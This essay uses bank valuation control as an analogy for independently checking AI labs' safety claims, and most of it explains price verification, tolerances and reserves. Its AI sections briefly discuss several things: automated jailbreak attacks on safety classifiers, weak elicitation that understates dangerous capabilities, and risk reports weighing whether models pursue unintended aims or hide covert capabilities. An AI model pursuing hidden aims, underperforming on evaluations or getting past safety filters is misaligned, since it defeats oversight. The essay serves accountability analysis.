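# Bank valuation control as a model for checking AI labs' safety claims

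## What banks and AI labs report about themselves

Valuation control is the group inside a bank that checks the values traders assign to their holdings. It sits outside the traders' chain of command because traders tend to earn more when those values are high. AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, also check their own work. Their staff test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, and their executives use the results to decide whether to release it.

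*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) has already scored twelve AI companies' safety policies against criteria adapted from older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The narrower comparison with valuation control is an analogy, and how far it holds depends on the details of both banks and AI labs, beginning with how a trader's opinion about a price turns into money.

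### From mark to bonus

A trading desk is a team that buys and sells one family of assets for a bank, such as corporate bonds or interest-rate options. Its holdings are called positions. At the end of the day or month, someone has to value each position, and that value is called the mark. Valuing shares in a large listed company takes no judgement, because the exchange publishes a price. But banks also hold many assets that trade rarely or only by private negotiation, and the trader who deals in them usually knows the most about their price.

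The mark matters because a bank counts gains on trading positions it has not yet sold. Leaving aside interest and other cash, a desk's profit on a position over a period is

profit = quantity held × (closing mark − opening mark)

with the purchase price standing in for the opening mark if the desk bought during the period. Take a desk that buys 100,000 bonds at $95 each in November. By 31 December nobody has traded the bond for weeks, and the trader marks it at $97. The desk shows a profit of $200,000. If a buyer would in fact have paid only $94, the desk had really lost $100,000, and the mark overstated its result by $300,000. Suppose the desk then sells at $94 in March. The new year's accounts take a loss of $300,000, and over the life of the position the total is a loss of $100,000, whatever the trader wrote in December. A false mark creates no money. It moves profit from one year into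 another, which is quite enough if the bank works out bonuses in January.

According to the chapter *Independent Price Verification* in the handbook *Effective Product Control*, traders may inflate their marks to earn a higher bonus or protect their jobs, typically when they are behind budget and want to conceal it. Traders who have already made their budget for the year may instead mark positions too low as December approaches, to carry some of the profit into the next year.

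Banks therefore don't let the trading desk give final approval to its own valuations. Under the Central Bank of Bahrain's rules on *Independent Price Verification*, for example, banks use daily marks mainly for management reporting between reporting dates, and determine profit and loss from prices verified by a unit outside the dealing room. Under international guidance quoted by A-Team Insight, the desk typically supplies the first estimate, but final approval "should not be the responsibility of the risk taking units".

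### Three ways to be wrong

Sometimes a mark is wrong because of an honest pricing error. Two competent people can price a thinly traded bond differently, and a trader can mistype a figure or enter last week's interest rate into a pricing model.

Mismarking is knowingly recording a value for a position that does not reflect what it would fetch. In early 2007, traders at Carnegie Investment Bank manipulated the valuations of trading positions, as Dunkley recounts in *Valuation separation*. The bank later hired an outside firm, SuperDerivatives, to value its equity derivatives independently. On paper, an honest error and a dishonest one can look identical. If a checker finds that the desk values a position at $97 and the market price is $94, the $3 gap doesn't show whether the error was deliberate.

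Rogue traders take positions without authority and hide them, and they may accurately value the positions they do record. Comparing prices won't expose the dangerous positions, because it covers only the recorded ones.

### Who checks whom

The three lines model is the usual way to divide the work of catching such faults. The business owns the risks it takes, a second group checks the business continuously, and internal audit periodically reviews both. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, issued the current version on 8 July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the second line as specialised risk functions that monitor and challenge the business, with enough organisational separation to notice patterns the business might miss.

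Valuation control fits that general description. The desk is the first line, which takes the position and values it. Valuation control is the second line and checks those values every month. Internal audit is the third line and checks whether valuation control is doing its job properly, without pricing the bonds again.

The second line is separate from the desk but not independent of the bank's management. Chartered IIA's *New lines* counts second-line work as a management responsibility, and on that view nobody can do it and be independent of management. Internal audit can claim to be independent of management because it answers to the board. If internal auditors take on second-line work, somebody else has to provide assurance about that work.

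### What a lab measures

An AI lab's safety claim is the counterpart of a bank's mark. The lab makes a statement about what its model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work, to justify training, using or releasing the model.

Some of these claims rest on capability evaluations, which test a model's abilities, especially dangerous ones. Labs publish many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its capability tests by area (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), then by the danger threshold each test relates to.

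A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a lab has committed to act differently. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open up new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The same week, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical'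 Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first time the company had rated any model Critical. The system card followed two days later. Astra still went ahead after crossing the threshold, but its safety case then depended on another claim, that the safeguards were good enough.

Some thresholds are much more precise than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an unusually concrete example. One way to cross its threshold for automated AI research is for progress to run at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic explains that if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double the pace brings roughly an 81-fold gain, because it contains two years' worth of progress. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies less than 25% for defining how much risk they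 would tolerate, and found that many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

Safeguard tests check whether the protections around a model hold up under attack. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers, which are filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, to block help with biological weapons. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks, or ways past these filters, at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a program that pays people for reporting them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated attacker, compared the results with bounties it ran between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. That conclusion may well be right, but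 Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the comparison itself.

All such tests depend on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance. One basic technique is best-of-N, letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so a tester who allows ten attempts will get very different results from one who allows a single attempt. Anthropic's policy-updates page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially understated its models' abilities, and said it had begun tracking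 such gaps.

A trader can make a desk look better by reporting a valuation that is too high, whereas a lab looks better when its model scores low on a test for dangerous capabilities. The lab can get a low score without recording anything false, by not trying very hard to elicit those capabilities.

### Who writes the risk report

A risk report brings the tests together in a written argument, with evidence, that the risk from a lab's models is at a stated level. Anthropic published the first under its current policy in February 2026. The next, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) builds on numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the list of threats the company considered is sufficient. Anthropic acknowledges in a passage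 on limitations that the first claim might be wrong, and the report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), but most readers will take away only that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents that involved its models.

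Mostly, the lab's own staff run the tests and write the argument. At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether it is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after that decision, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, in which case they must also approve it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs.

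Outsiders also take part in testing and review. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, tested alignment for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried out the risk-report format in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Two colleagues reviewed that work, and METR, an outside evaluation organisation, reviewed it separately. METR has since reviewed parts of the August 2026 report on differing terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data. The reviewers agreed that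 catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Labs can make honest errors too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used the August report to disclose that it had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors, and to downgrade a safety verdict it had given itself in February. Because Anthropic published the correction itself, the natural comparison is a pricing error that someone eventually caught. But the correction alone cannot show who knew what beforehand, and neither could the $3 gap on the bond.

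### The two side by side

Reporting a good number brings larger, though less personal, rewards at an AI lab than on any trading desk. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Shareholders who paid that price presumably want products. Yet *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Commercial pressure evidently doesn't settle every decision, but it does make a reassuring safety claim worth a great deal of money to the organisation making it.

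| | Trading desk | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the number | The traders who hold the position; valuation control checks it | The lab's own staff, with outside testers on some questions |
| What it decides | Reported profit and, through it, bonuses | Whether the lab trains, uses or releases a model, and with what safeguards |
| Who gains from a flattering number | The trader and the desk | The lab and its shareholders, through earlier release and cheaper safeguards |
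| Who bears the loss if it is wrong | The bank's shareholders first, then its creditors | Largely people outside the lab |

The analogy is weakest in the bottom row. When a bank discovers a bad mark, it books a loss, and the eventual sale of the bond settles any dispute about its value. A lab's rating of "low" may never be tested that way, or may be tested too late. Stelling and colleagues point out that some of the harms at issue could be irreversible or global, which leaves little room to learn from accidents.

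There are broadly three views on how to check labs' safety claims. One is that labs should set up an internal verification team, separate from the teams that make the claims. Another is to rely on outside auditors, because a lab's employees cannot credibly judge claims worth so much to the lab. The most sceptical view is that both proposals are premature until researchers find ways to make safety claims checkable at all.

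## How a bank checks its traders' prices

A bank's valuation control group does its main check at the end of each month. The handbook chapter *Independent Price Verification* describes a full check of everything the bank carries at fair value, usually with a smaller one in mid-month. Fair value is the price a position would fetch in an orderly sale that day, and a mark should estimate that price.

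Suppose a desk holds corporate bonds with a face value of $200 million and marks them at 101.2 on the last trading day of the month. Dealers quote bond prices per 100 of face value, so the desk is valuing its holding at $202.4 million. Valuation control has to check whether anyone outside the desk would agree with that valuation.

### Freezing the positions and finding prices

The group first copies the desk's positions and marks as they stand at an agreed time, and ignores later changes. Otherwise it might compare a mark from four o'clock with a price from six and mistake a move in the market for an error. A trader who could still edit the marks might also wait for the independent prices and copy them. In *Prudent valuation guidance* (2019), the Basel Committee, the international body of central banks and supervisors that sets banking standards, lists the timing of closing prices among what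 a bank's written policies must settle.

Next the group gathers prices. For a listed share it takes the exchange's closing price. For a bond it may ask brokers, who arrange trades between dealers. The Basel Committee accepts quotes from several brokers if they are independent and reputable. The Committee's *Accounting issues* (2026) tells banks judging a price source to consider whether its quotes are binding offers or only opinions, how old the price is, how many independent sources there are and how far they disagree. A price from a seller who had to sell in a hurry gets little weight.

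Valuation control has to find these sources itself, because a broker who depends on the desk for business may simply repeat the trader's number. In this case three brokers quote 100.4, 100.6 and 100.8, which average 100.6. If only one had been willing to quote, the bank might have set aside a reserve to cover uncertainty about the price.

### Prices pooled by competitors

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on some other price, such as an interest rate or a share index. Many trade only by private negotiation, so they have no closing price, and the two parties keep the terms to themselves. Each bank that deals in these contracts has its own estimate of their value but would rather not show it to the others. A consensus pricing service collects the banks' estimates and sends back only the average.

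S&P Global runs Totem, the best-known consensus pricing service, and says valuation control groups around the world use it to check derivatives on shares, interest rates, currencies and commodities (S&P Global, 2025). Ergun and Uthemann (2020) explain in *Higher-Order Uncertainty in Financial Markets* that at month end each bank fills in a spreadsheet with its best estimate of the mid-price, halfway between the buying and selling prices, at a specified time. It also enters some of the inputs to that estimate, such as the dividend yield it assumed. Totem rejects submissions that look wrong and withholds that period's consensus price from the banks that sent them. Banks join to get that price, so they have a reason to submit carefully.

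Totem then usually drops the highest and lowest accepted figures and averages the rest. Suppose eight banks submit 20.0, 20.1, 20.2, 20.2, 20.3, 20.4, 20.5 and 23.0. A plain average would be about 20.6, higher than seven of the eight figures, but without the two extremes it is about 20.3. With fewer than seven accepted submissions, Totem keeps the extremes, so a single odd figure distorts the average most when the fewest banks submit.

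A bank can contest the result. According to KPMG's *Beyond Consensus* (2024), it must produce proof of a qualifying trade that supports its own figure, and the trader usually supplies that proof. The trading desk can therefore take part in the check at this stage, but only if it has a transaction to show.

Ergun and Uthemann think banks have less temptation to rig Totem's average than they had with Libor, a benchmark interest rate that also relied on banks' submissions and that some banks rigged. No derivatives pay out according to Totem's prices, and each contract has about 30 submitters on average. If Totem drops two of 30 figures, a bank that shifts its own by one point, while staying within the range of the others, moves the average by only 1/28 of a point.

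Estimates by Ergun and Uthemann suggest that a consensus price mainly gives a bank information about other banks' opinions, though how much it reveals about value is less certain. They used the individual submissions for options on the S&P 500 share index from December 2002 to February 2015 to estimate a model of how dealers learn from one another. In that model, seeing the consensus price reduced a dealer's uncertainty about an option's value by at most 4.6%. For the options with the most extreme terms, it reduced uncertainty about what other dealers thought by between 5% and 37.8%. These figures are estimates from a model rather than direct measurements.

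Comparing a bank's prices with the consensus makes some sense for accounting purposes, because fair value depends on what other people would pay. But if every bank makes the same mistake, every valuation control group will find its own bank in line with the consensus. Banks also complained to KPMG that competitors who rarely deal in an instrument can distort the consensus figure for those who deal in it often.

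A bank can compare its past valuations with prices from actual trades, which is called back-testing. When the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed auditors' reports on banks, it found that some banks weren't doing this systematically. In *Thematic feedback from the 2022/2023 round of written auditor reporting*, Saporta (2023) told banks' finance chiefs that better back-testing would make the banks less reliant on consensus prices that aren't based on executed trades.

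### Applying the tolerance

With its independent prices in hand, valuation control compares them with the marks. For the bond, the gap is

101.2 − 100.6 = 0.6 points, and 0.6% of $200 million = $1.2 million.

The bank acts on the $1.2 million difference only if the price gap exceeds its tolerance, the largest gap it leaves uncorrected. In the American Bankers Association's description of the process, a gap above this threshold triggers an investigation and possibly an adjustment. With the same quotes, the bond fails the check at a tolerance of 0.5 points and the desk faces a correction, but at 0.75 points the bond passes and the desk keeps the $1.2 million in its reported profit.

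A bank needs some tolerance. The three brokers disagree by 0.4 points, and they may all be honest and competent. With a tolerance of 0.1, valuation control would spend its month disputing meaningless differences. But a tolerance of 0.75 looks generous here. It is almost four times the distance from the average to either outer quote, and it allows a mark higher than any broker's price.

If the mark fails, valuation control asks the desk to explain it. A good explanation might be that the desk sold some of the same bonds that afternoon at 101.1, that the brokers priced a similar bond from the same company by mistake, or that they quoted bids (the prices at which dealers would buy) while the desk marked at the mid-price. The Basel Committee wants banks to use the more cautious side of the market unless they are significant market-makers in the position and can close it out at mid-price. The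 trader's confidence that the bond is worth more is not a good explanation on its own.

If the desk has no good answer, the bank corrects the books. Moving the mark to 100.6 takes the full $1.2 million out of the month's profit. If the bank's policy were to move a failed mark only to the edge of the tolerance, then with a tolerance of 0.5 the new mark would be 101.1, and the desk would lose $200,000 and keep the other $1 million. A bank's policy therefore has to specify both when to correct a mark and where to move it.

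The results then go to a committee. JPMorganChase's *Audited financial statements 2025* describe a Valuation Governance Forum of senior finance and risk executives, with smaller forums for each main business. The head of the bank's Valuation Control Group chairs the main forum, so the person presenting the disagreements runs the meeting and does not need the traders' invitation to attend. The Basel Committee expects banks to have a clear process for settling significant disagreements over adjustments quickly, and for taking material valuation problems to the board or one of its committees. Once the responsible executives sign off, the verified values go into the accounts.

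### Twenty gaps in the same direction

Now suppose the bank uses the tolerance of 0.75, and the desk holds twenty positions like this one, each marked 0.6 points too high. Every position passes, but the desk has overstated their total value by 20 × $1.2 million, or $24 million. A committee that sees only a list of failures won't see this overstatement.

The fault lies in checking each position alone. If the gaps came from honest differences of opinion, some would flatter the desk and others would hurt it. Assume for the moment that each gap is equally likely to go either way and that the gaps are independent of one another. The chance that all twenty would favour the desk is then

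(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000.

Less extreme patterns are informative too. Fifteen or more of the twenty would favour the desk only about 2% of the time.

Adding up the gaps in dollars helps for the same reason. If 20 gaps of $1.2 million each are independent and have random signs, they mostly cancel out, and their total is typically about $5.4 million (the standard deviation, $1.2 million × √20). If they all point the same way, they add up to $24 million. A second limit on the desk's total, say $10 million, would catch this desk, and an honest desk would rarely exceed it.

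The Basel Committee expects independent checking to "reveal any error or bias in pricing", but a tolerance applied to one position at a time is a poor way to find bias. It can even encourage bias, because a trader who knows that the limit is 0.75 points can mark every position 0.7 points too high without exceeding it.

When testing the direction of the gaps, valuation control should count those that raise the desk's profit, which are not always marks that are too high. A desk that has sold a bond short, meaning it has sold a borrowed bond and must buy one back later, profits from a mark that is too low. The test also has to catch the December habit of marking low. *Independent Price Verification* calls this conservative marking and the opposite aggressive marking, but both produce false accounts.

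In practice, the gaps are seldom independent. If all twenty bonds come from companies in one industry, and the brokers haven't updated their quotes since that industry's prices rose, an honest desk could price all twenty above the quotes. So a lopsided count is a good reason to investigate, but the one-in-a-million figure should not be used to discipline anyone.

### When nobody quotes a price

Accountants sort fair values into three levels according to how much of the value an outsider could observe. JPMorganChase gives the definitions under US rules:

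| Level | What the value relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unadjusted quoted prices for the identical item in an active market | A listed share |
| 2 | Quoted prices for similar items, or other inputs that outsiders can observe for nearly the whole life of the contract | An ordinary interest-rate swap |
| 3 | At least one important input that nobody outside can observe | A stake in a private company |

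An instrument's level depends on the least observable input that significantly affects its value. Suppose a bank holds a ten-year option on a commodity, but usable market prices extend only five years ahead. The bank can look up the interest rate and today's commodity price, but it has to estimate how much the price will swing in the later years. If that estimate significantly affects the option's value, the whole option belongs in Level 3, even if the bank can observe every other input.

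Level 3 is a small part of a large bank's assets. At the end of 2025, according to JPMorganChase's *Fair value measurement*, the bank held about $790 billion of Level 1 assets, $1,563 billion of Level 2 and $25 billion of Level 3, or about 1% of the total, before it offset derivatives against each other. Goldman Sachs held $20 billion of Level 3 assets, or about 2%, based on the figures in *Fair Value Measurements*. Still, a 5% error on JPMorganChase's Level 3 assets would come to more than $1.2 billion. The bank also had to value $67 billion of Level 3 liabilities, most of it long-term debt it had issued.

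Level 2, the huge middle category, deserves at least as much attention. Its inputs are observable, but there is still plenty of room to disagree about which bonds are similar enough to compare. Banks could also be tempted to move awkward positions between categories. The Basel Committee expects senior management to control any reclassification and warns against using it to get around accounting requirements.

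When a bank values a position with a model, valuation control checks the model's inputs. It may not find a price for the ten-year option, but it can find an independent interest rate. For an input that nobody quotes, JPMorganChase lists several less direct checks. When a client ends a trade early, the bank and the client have to agree on a price, which is evidence about similar trades still on the books. Valuation control can also compare an input with those the bank uses for similar products, or split a complicated product into simpler parts and value them separately. Finally, it can wait to see whether the cash a position pays matches what the model predicted, which is slow but gives a result that is hard to dispute.

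Recent trades also need interpretation. When there is little trading, the last sale may have come from a fund that had to raise cash quickly. The Basel Committee wants banks to consider such prices without automatically treating them as decisive. This is sensible, but it also lets a trading desk try to explain away any price it dislikes.

The model can be wrong even if every input is right, so banks have another group check it. At JPMorganChase, a model-review team must approve new models and material changes before anyone uses them. The policy allows exceptions, for which the reviewers can impose conditions such as a limit on trading. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory guidance for assessing banks’ financial instrument fair value practices* (2009) says reviewers should examine a model's mathematics and assumptions, vary its inputs to see how much its output changes, and compare that output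 with market prices or an independent model. It also says a bank should keep a secure copy of each model and use it periodically to check valuations, so that nobody can alter the traders' version unnoticed.

Price checks and model reviews should inform each other. The Basel Committee asks banks to set numerical thresholds, wherever possible, at which bad results from price verification trigger another review of the model. If a model's values keep differing from market prices by similar amounts, correcting each position every month doesn't fix the model.

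### Explaining the profit every day

A monthly check leaves several weeks in which a false mark can sit on the books. Banks partly fill the gap by breaking down each desk's profit into its causes, usually every day. In simplified form,

unexplained profit = reported profit − (effect of market moves + interest earned + profit on new trades).

In the example of the $200 million of bonds, a fall of 0.01 percentage points in market yields raises their value by about $90,000. If yields fall by 0.02 points one day, the bonds should gain about $180,000. They also earn about $25,000 a day in interest, so if the desk makes no new trades, its profit that day should be about $205,000. If it reports $265,000, the remaining $60,000 needs an explanation.

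A difference of $60,000 is only 0.03 points on this position, but a trader who adds 0.03 points to the mark on each of 20 trading days will have added 0.6 points by the end of the month, which is the whole $1.2 million. The direction of small daily differences therefore matters just as it does for small monthly ones, and someone should keep a running total.

The method can miss false profits on corporate bonds. Part of a corporate bond's yield is its credit spread, the extra return that investors demand over a government bond. If the bank calculates the spread from the desk's own mark, a trader who raises the mark also lowers the spread. The software then attributes the false profit to an improvement in credit and leaves none of it unexplained. The bank can detect this only with an independent measure of the spread, taken from comparable bonds or outside quotes.

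The Basel Committee treats this breakdown of profit as a key part of valuation control and wants its results to inform price verification and model review. The breakdown can also expose suspicious profits that a price comparison would miss, such as large profits at a desk allowed to take only small risks, even if every recorded price is correct.

### Collateral calls

For many derivatives, the bank's counterparty has a financial reason to challenge the bank's valuation. A swap that is worth $10 million to one party should be worth minus $10 million to the other, and both parties value it regularly. Under the collateral agreements that JPMorganChase describes, the party whose position has negative value typically posts cash or securities to cover that amount, less any agreed threshold.

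Suppose a bank marks a swap at $10 million in its own favour and, with no threshold, asks the counterparty for that much collateral. The counterparty values the swap at $7 million and refuses to send more. The $3 million dispute doesn't establish who is right, since the counterparty has its own reasons to prefer a low number. But its opinion is useful because it has to hand over collateral if it agrees with an inflated mark, whereas a broker loses nothing by agreeing. If a desk has many disputes and its mark is always higher, a senior person should look into them, as JPMorgan found during its 2012 losses on credit derivatives.

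Still, collateral can't replace price verification. When a bank has bought bonds outright, it has no counterparty to dispute their value. Collateral agreements usually cover the net value of all the trades between two firms, so if one swap is marked $3 million too high and another $3 million too low, the errors cancel out. And if both firms take their inputs from the same consensus service, they may agree on the same wrong value. JPMorganChase uses trends in collateral valuations as one of the extra checks on positions for which it has no independent price.

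### The 2009 Basel guidance

Most of these practices predate the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, but the crisis showed how unevenly banks applied them. In August 2008 the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) fined Credit Suisse £5.6 million for failing to stop traders deliberately mispricing assets. On the same day the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, wrote to the heads of banks and investment firms. *Stop firing crucial back-office staff, FSA warns banks* (Farrell, 2008) reports that Sants told them to improve their checks and to stop dismissing valuation control staff. Banks had apparently been saving money by cutting the staff who check prices when prices were hardest to check. According to A-Team Insight, Sants also called for control staff to be trained to challenge traders.

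The Basel Committee's guidance, published eight months later in April 2009, makes the board ultimately responsible for how a bank values its positions. The Committee calls it a fundamental feature of adequate control that traders don't give final approval to their own valuations. The unit that verifies prices needs its own reporting line and must get its prices independently of the trading desk. A bank can easily have one of these protections without the other. For example, a checker may report to the finance director but get every price from the trader's favourite broker, so the check isn't really independent.

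The Basel Committee wants the staff who check traders' prices to report ultimately to an executive director on the main board. At JPMorganChase, the Valuation Control Group is part of the finance function. Both arrangements make the checkers independent of the head of trading, but they still answer to an executive who has an interest in the bank reporting good results.

The Basel Committee expects a bank to have enough skilled people to value its positions during market stress and rapid growth as well as in quiet times. Before a desk starts trading a new product, the risk, control and finance staff who will measure and value it should take part in the approval, because that is the best time to find out whether anyone can verify its price.

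The guidance also warns against relying too heavily on a single source of information, and says the board remains responsible even when the bank buys prices from an outside service. Banks have been slower to change. KPMG found Totem far ahead of its rivals, and reported that UK supervisors had written to individual firms in 2022 about banks' dependence on it. The banks KPMG interviewed saw little reason to switch, and disagreed about whether the rules required them to find a second supplier.

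The Basel Committee expects internal and external auditors to put considerable resources into reviewing a bank's controls, the evidence behind its valuations and its price verification process. It also expects them to test the values of significant transactions. An auditor might take a sample of traders' prices that passed verification and ask who chose the brokers whose quotes were used to check them.

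The 2026 version keeps nearly all of this and adds back-testing to the model checks. Both versions describe what supervisors expect of banks, and national authorities decide how much becomes law. Under the Basel text, a unit independent of the dealing room "should" verify prices at least monthly. Bahrain's central bank, in *Independent Price Verification*, changed the word to "must". EU law sets the same monthly minimum, according to KPMG, while the UK regulator wants banks to be able to check more often. KPMG also found that banks tend to see better price data as a cost, and to pay for it when it will keep them out of trouble with a regulator or save them money.

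## How a bank sets reserves for prices it cannot confirm

Even after valuation control corrects the bond's mark to 100.6, the bank can't expect to sell $200 million of bonds at that price. The 100.6 is a mid-price, and a bank selling the bonds has to accept the dealers' bid. If the bid is 100.2, the bank would receive $200.4 million, $0.8 million less than the verified mark implies.

A reserve, which accountants call a valuation adjustment, is an amount the bank subtracts from a position's value for costs or doubts that the mark leaves out. It lowers the desk's reported profit straight away, before the bank has sold anything or lost any money.

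### The main reserves

The $0.8 million is a close-out reserve. It covers half the gap between the bid and the offer, which is the price at which dealers would sell (here 101.0). If the bank later sells at 100.2, it books no further loss, and if it sells at 100.4, it books a gain of $0.4 million.

A dealer who bids 100.2 may want only $2 million of the bonds, and a concentration reserve covers the difficulty of selling the rest. Suppose the whole market trades $10 million of this bond a day, and the bank can sell $2 million a day without pushing the price down much. Selling its $200 million position then takes 100 trading days. If the price typically moves 0.2 points a day at random, the average price the bank gets by selling evenly over that period will typically differ from today's by about 0.2 × √(100/3), or 1.15 points. On this position that is $2.3 million, nearly three times the close-out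 reserve.

Accounting rules limit this reserve. The Basel Committee notes that in its published accounts, a bank can't discount Level 1 instruments for the size of its holding, although it may do so for risk management. A bank that owns a tenth of a listed company therefore reports the shares at the full exchange price, which it would be very unlikely to get if it sold them all at once.

A model reserve covers the possibility that buyers would use a different model. Suppose the bank's model values the ten-year commodity option at $10 million, and two other credible models give $9.7 million and $9.2 million. If a buyer would want $300,000 off the price because of that disagreement, the bank should reserve that amount.

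The bank may also doubt an input to the model. Suppose it assumes that the commodity's price will have a volatility (the usual measure of how much a price swings) of 25% a year in the later years, but a buyer would probably assume 23%. If each percentage point changes the option's value by $200,000, the reserve for this unobservable input is $400,000. The bank has to make sure this reserve doesn't overlap with the one for its choice of model. If the other models gave lower values only because their users assumed lower volatility, the bank would be reserving twice for the same uncertainty.

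### Who can release a reserve

Releasing a reserve means adding it back to profit. Suppose the bond's bid rises to 100.4 while the mid-price stays at 100.6. Selling now costs only 0.2 points, so the bank should cut the reserve to $0.4 million and release the other $0.4 million. But if the desk persuades someone that the gap between bid and mid-price has narrowed when it hasn't, its profit rises by the same $0.4 million. Price verification won't catch this because it checks only the mid-price, which is correct, so a trader who cannot raise the mark could increase profit by shrinking the reserve instead.

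The Basel Committee therefore expects an independent control group to authorise valuation adjustments and monitor them afterwards. It suggests giving this role to the staff who verify prices, the financial control unit or the team that reviews models. Model reviewers would naturally propose model reserves, and valuation control would propose the rest. Senior management has to agree to significant reserves. The control group should also decide when to release reserves, based on evidence such as narrower quotes, a smaller position or a new market for an input that had none. Traders can supply that evidence, as they do in price disputes, but they shouldn't decide whether it is good enough.

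In one bank's undated description of its process, also titled *Independent Price Verification*, the control group calculates price corrections and reserves at each month-end, then goes through them at a meeting with the business, finance, accounting and risk staff. It circulates a report showing every balance and its change since the previous month. It looks more closely at portfolios with more than $1 million of either corrections or reserves, and it reviews the individual balances because a net figure can hide amounts that offset each other.

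### Profit on the first day

Sometimes a bank's model shows a profit as soon as the bank makes a trade. Suppose the bank bought the ten-year option from a client for $9 million, and its model values the option at $10 million after reserves. The $1 million difference is a day-one profit. It might be a fair reward for finding a client who wanted to sell, or it might come entirely from an optimistic guess about volatility in the later years.

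Under IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for financial instruments, the bank generally has to defer such a profit if the valuation depends on important unobservable inputs. It then recognises the profit gradually, or sooner if those inputs become observable. US accounting rules no longer require this deferral.

If the bank spreads the $1 million evenly over ten years, it reports $100,000 a year. Usable market prices extend five years ahead, so after five years they cover the option's whole remaining life. The bank can then check its volatility estimate against those prices and, if they confirm it, recognise the remaining $500,000. If they don't, the desk has at least not collected bonuses on the full $1 million in the first year.

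For a deferral, the bank only has to admit that nobody can check its model yet. It doesn't have to estimate how wrong the model might be, as it would for a reserve. Without deferral, a desk could earn more by seeking out products that nobody else can price.

### The 90% test

Fair value is meant to be an unbiased estimate, so even a bank that estimates it well will sell assets for less than the estimate about as often as for more. That is a problem for supervisors, who want to know how much capital the bank would have left if its estimates turned out too high. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything, and overvalued assets make a bank's capital look larger than it is.

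The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), usually called the Capital Requirements Regulation, addresses prices that banks cannot confirm through rules on prudent valuation. Article 105 requires banks to value positions with an "appropriate degree of certainty", and Article 34 makes them deduct any shortfall from Common Equity Tier 1, the best-quality capital. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2016) quantifies that certainty by requiring a bank to estimate a price that it is 90% confident it could sell at or above.

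Suppose recent trades and firm quotes give valuation control ten equally plausible selling prices for the bond:

99.7, 99.9, 100.1, 100.1, 100.2, 100.2, 100.3, 100.4, 100.5, 100.6

The ten prices average 100.2, which is the price in the accounts. Nine of them are 99.9 or higher, so 99.9 is the prudent price. This is 0.3 points below the price in the accounts, a shortfall of $0.6 million.

| Step | Price | Value of the position | What falls |
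|---|---|---|---|
| Desk's mark | 101.2 | $202.4 million | |
| Verified mid-price | 100.6 | $201.2 million | Profit, by $1.2 million |
| After the close-out reserve | 100.2 | $200.4 million | Profit, by a further $0.8 million |
| 90%-confidence price | 99.9 | $199.8 million | Capital, by $0.6 million before any allowance for diversification |

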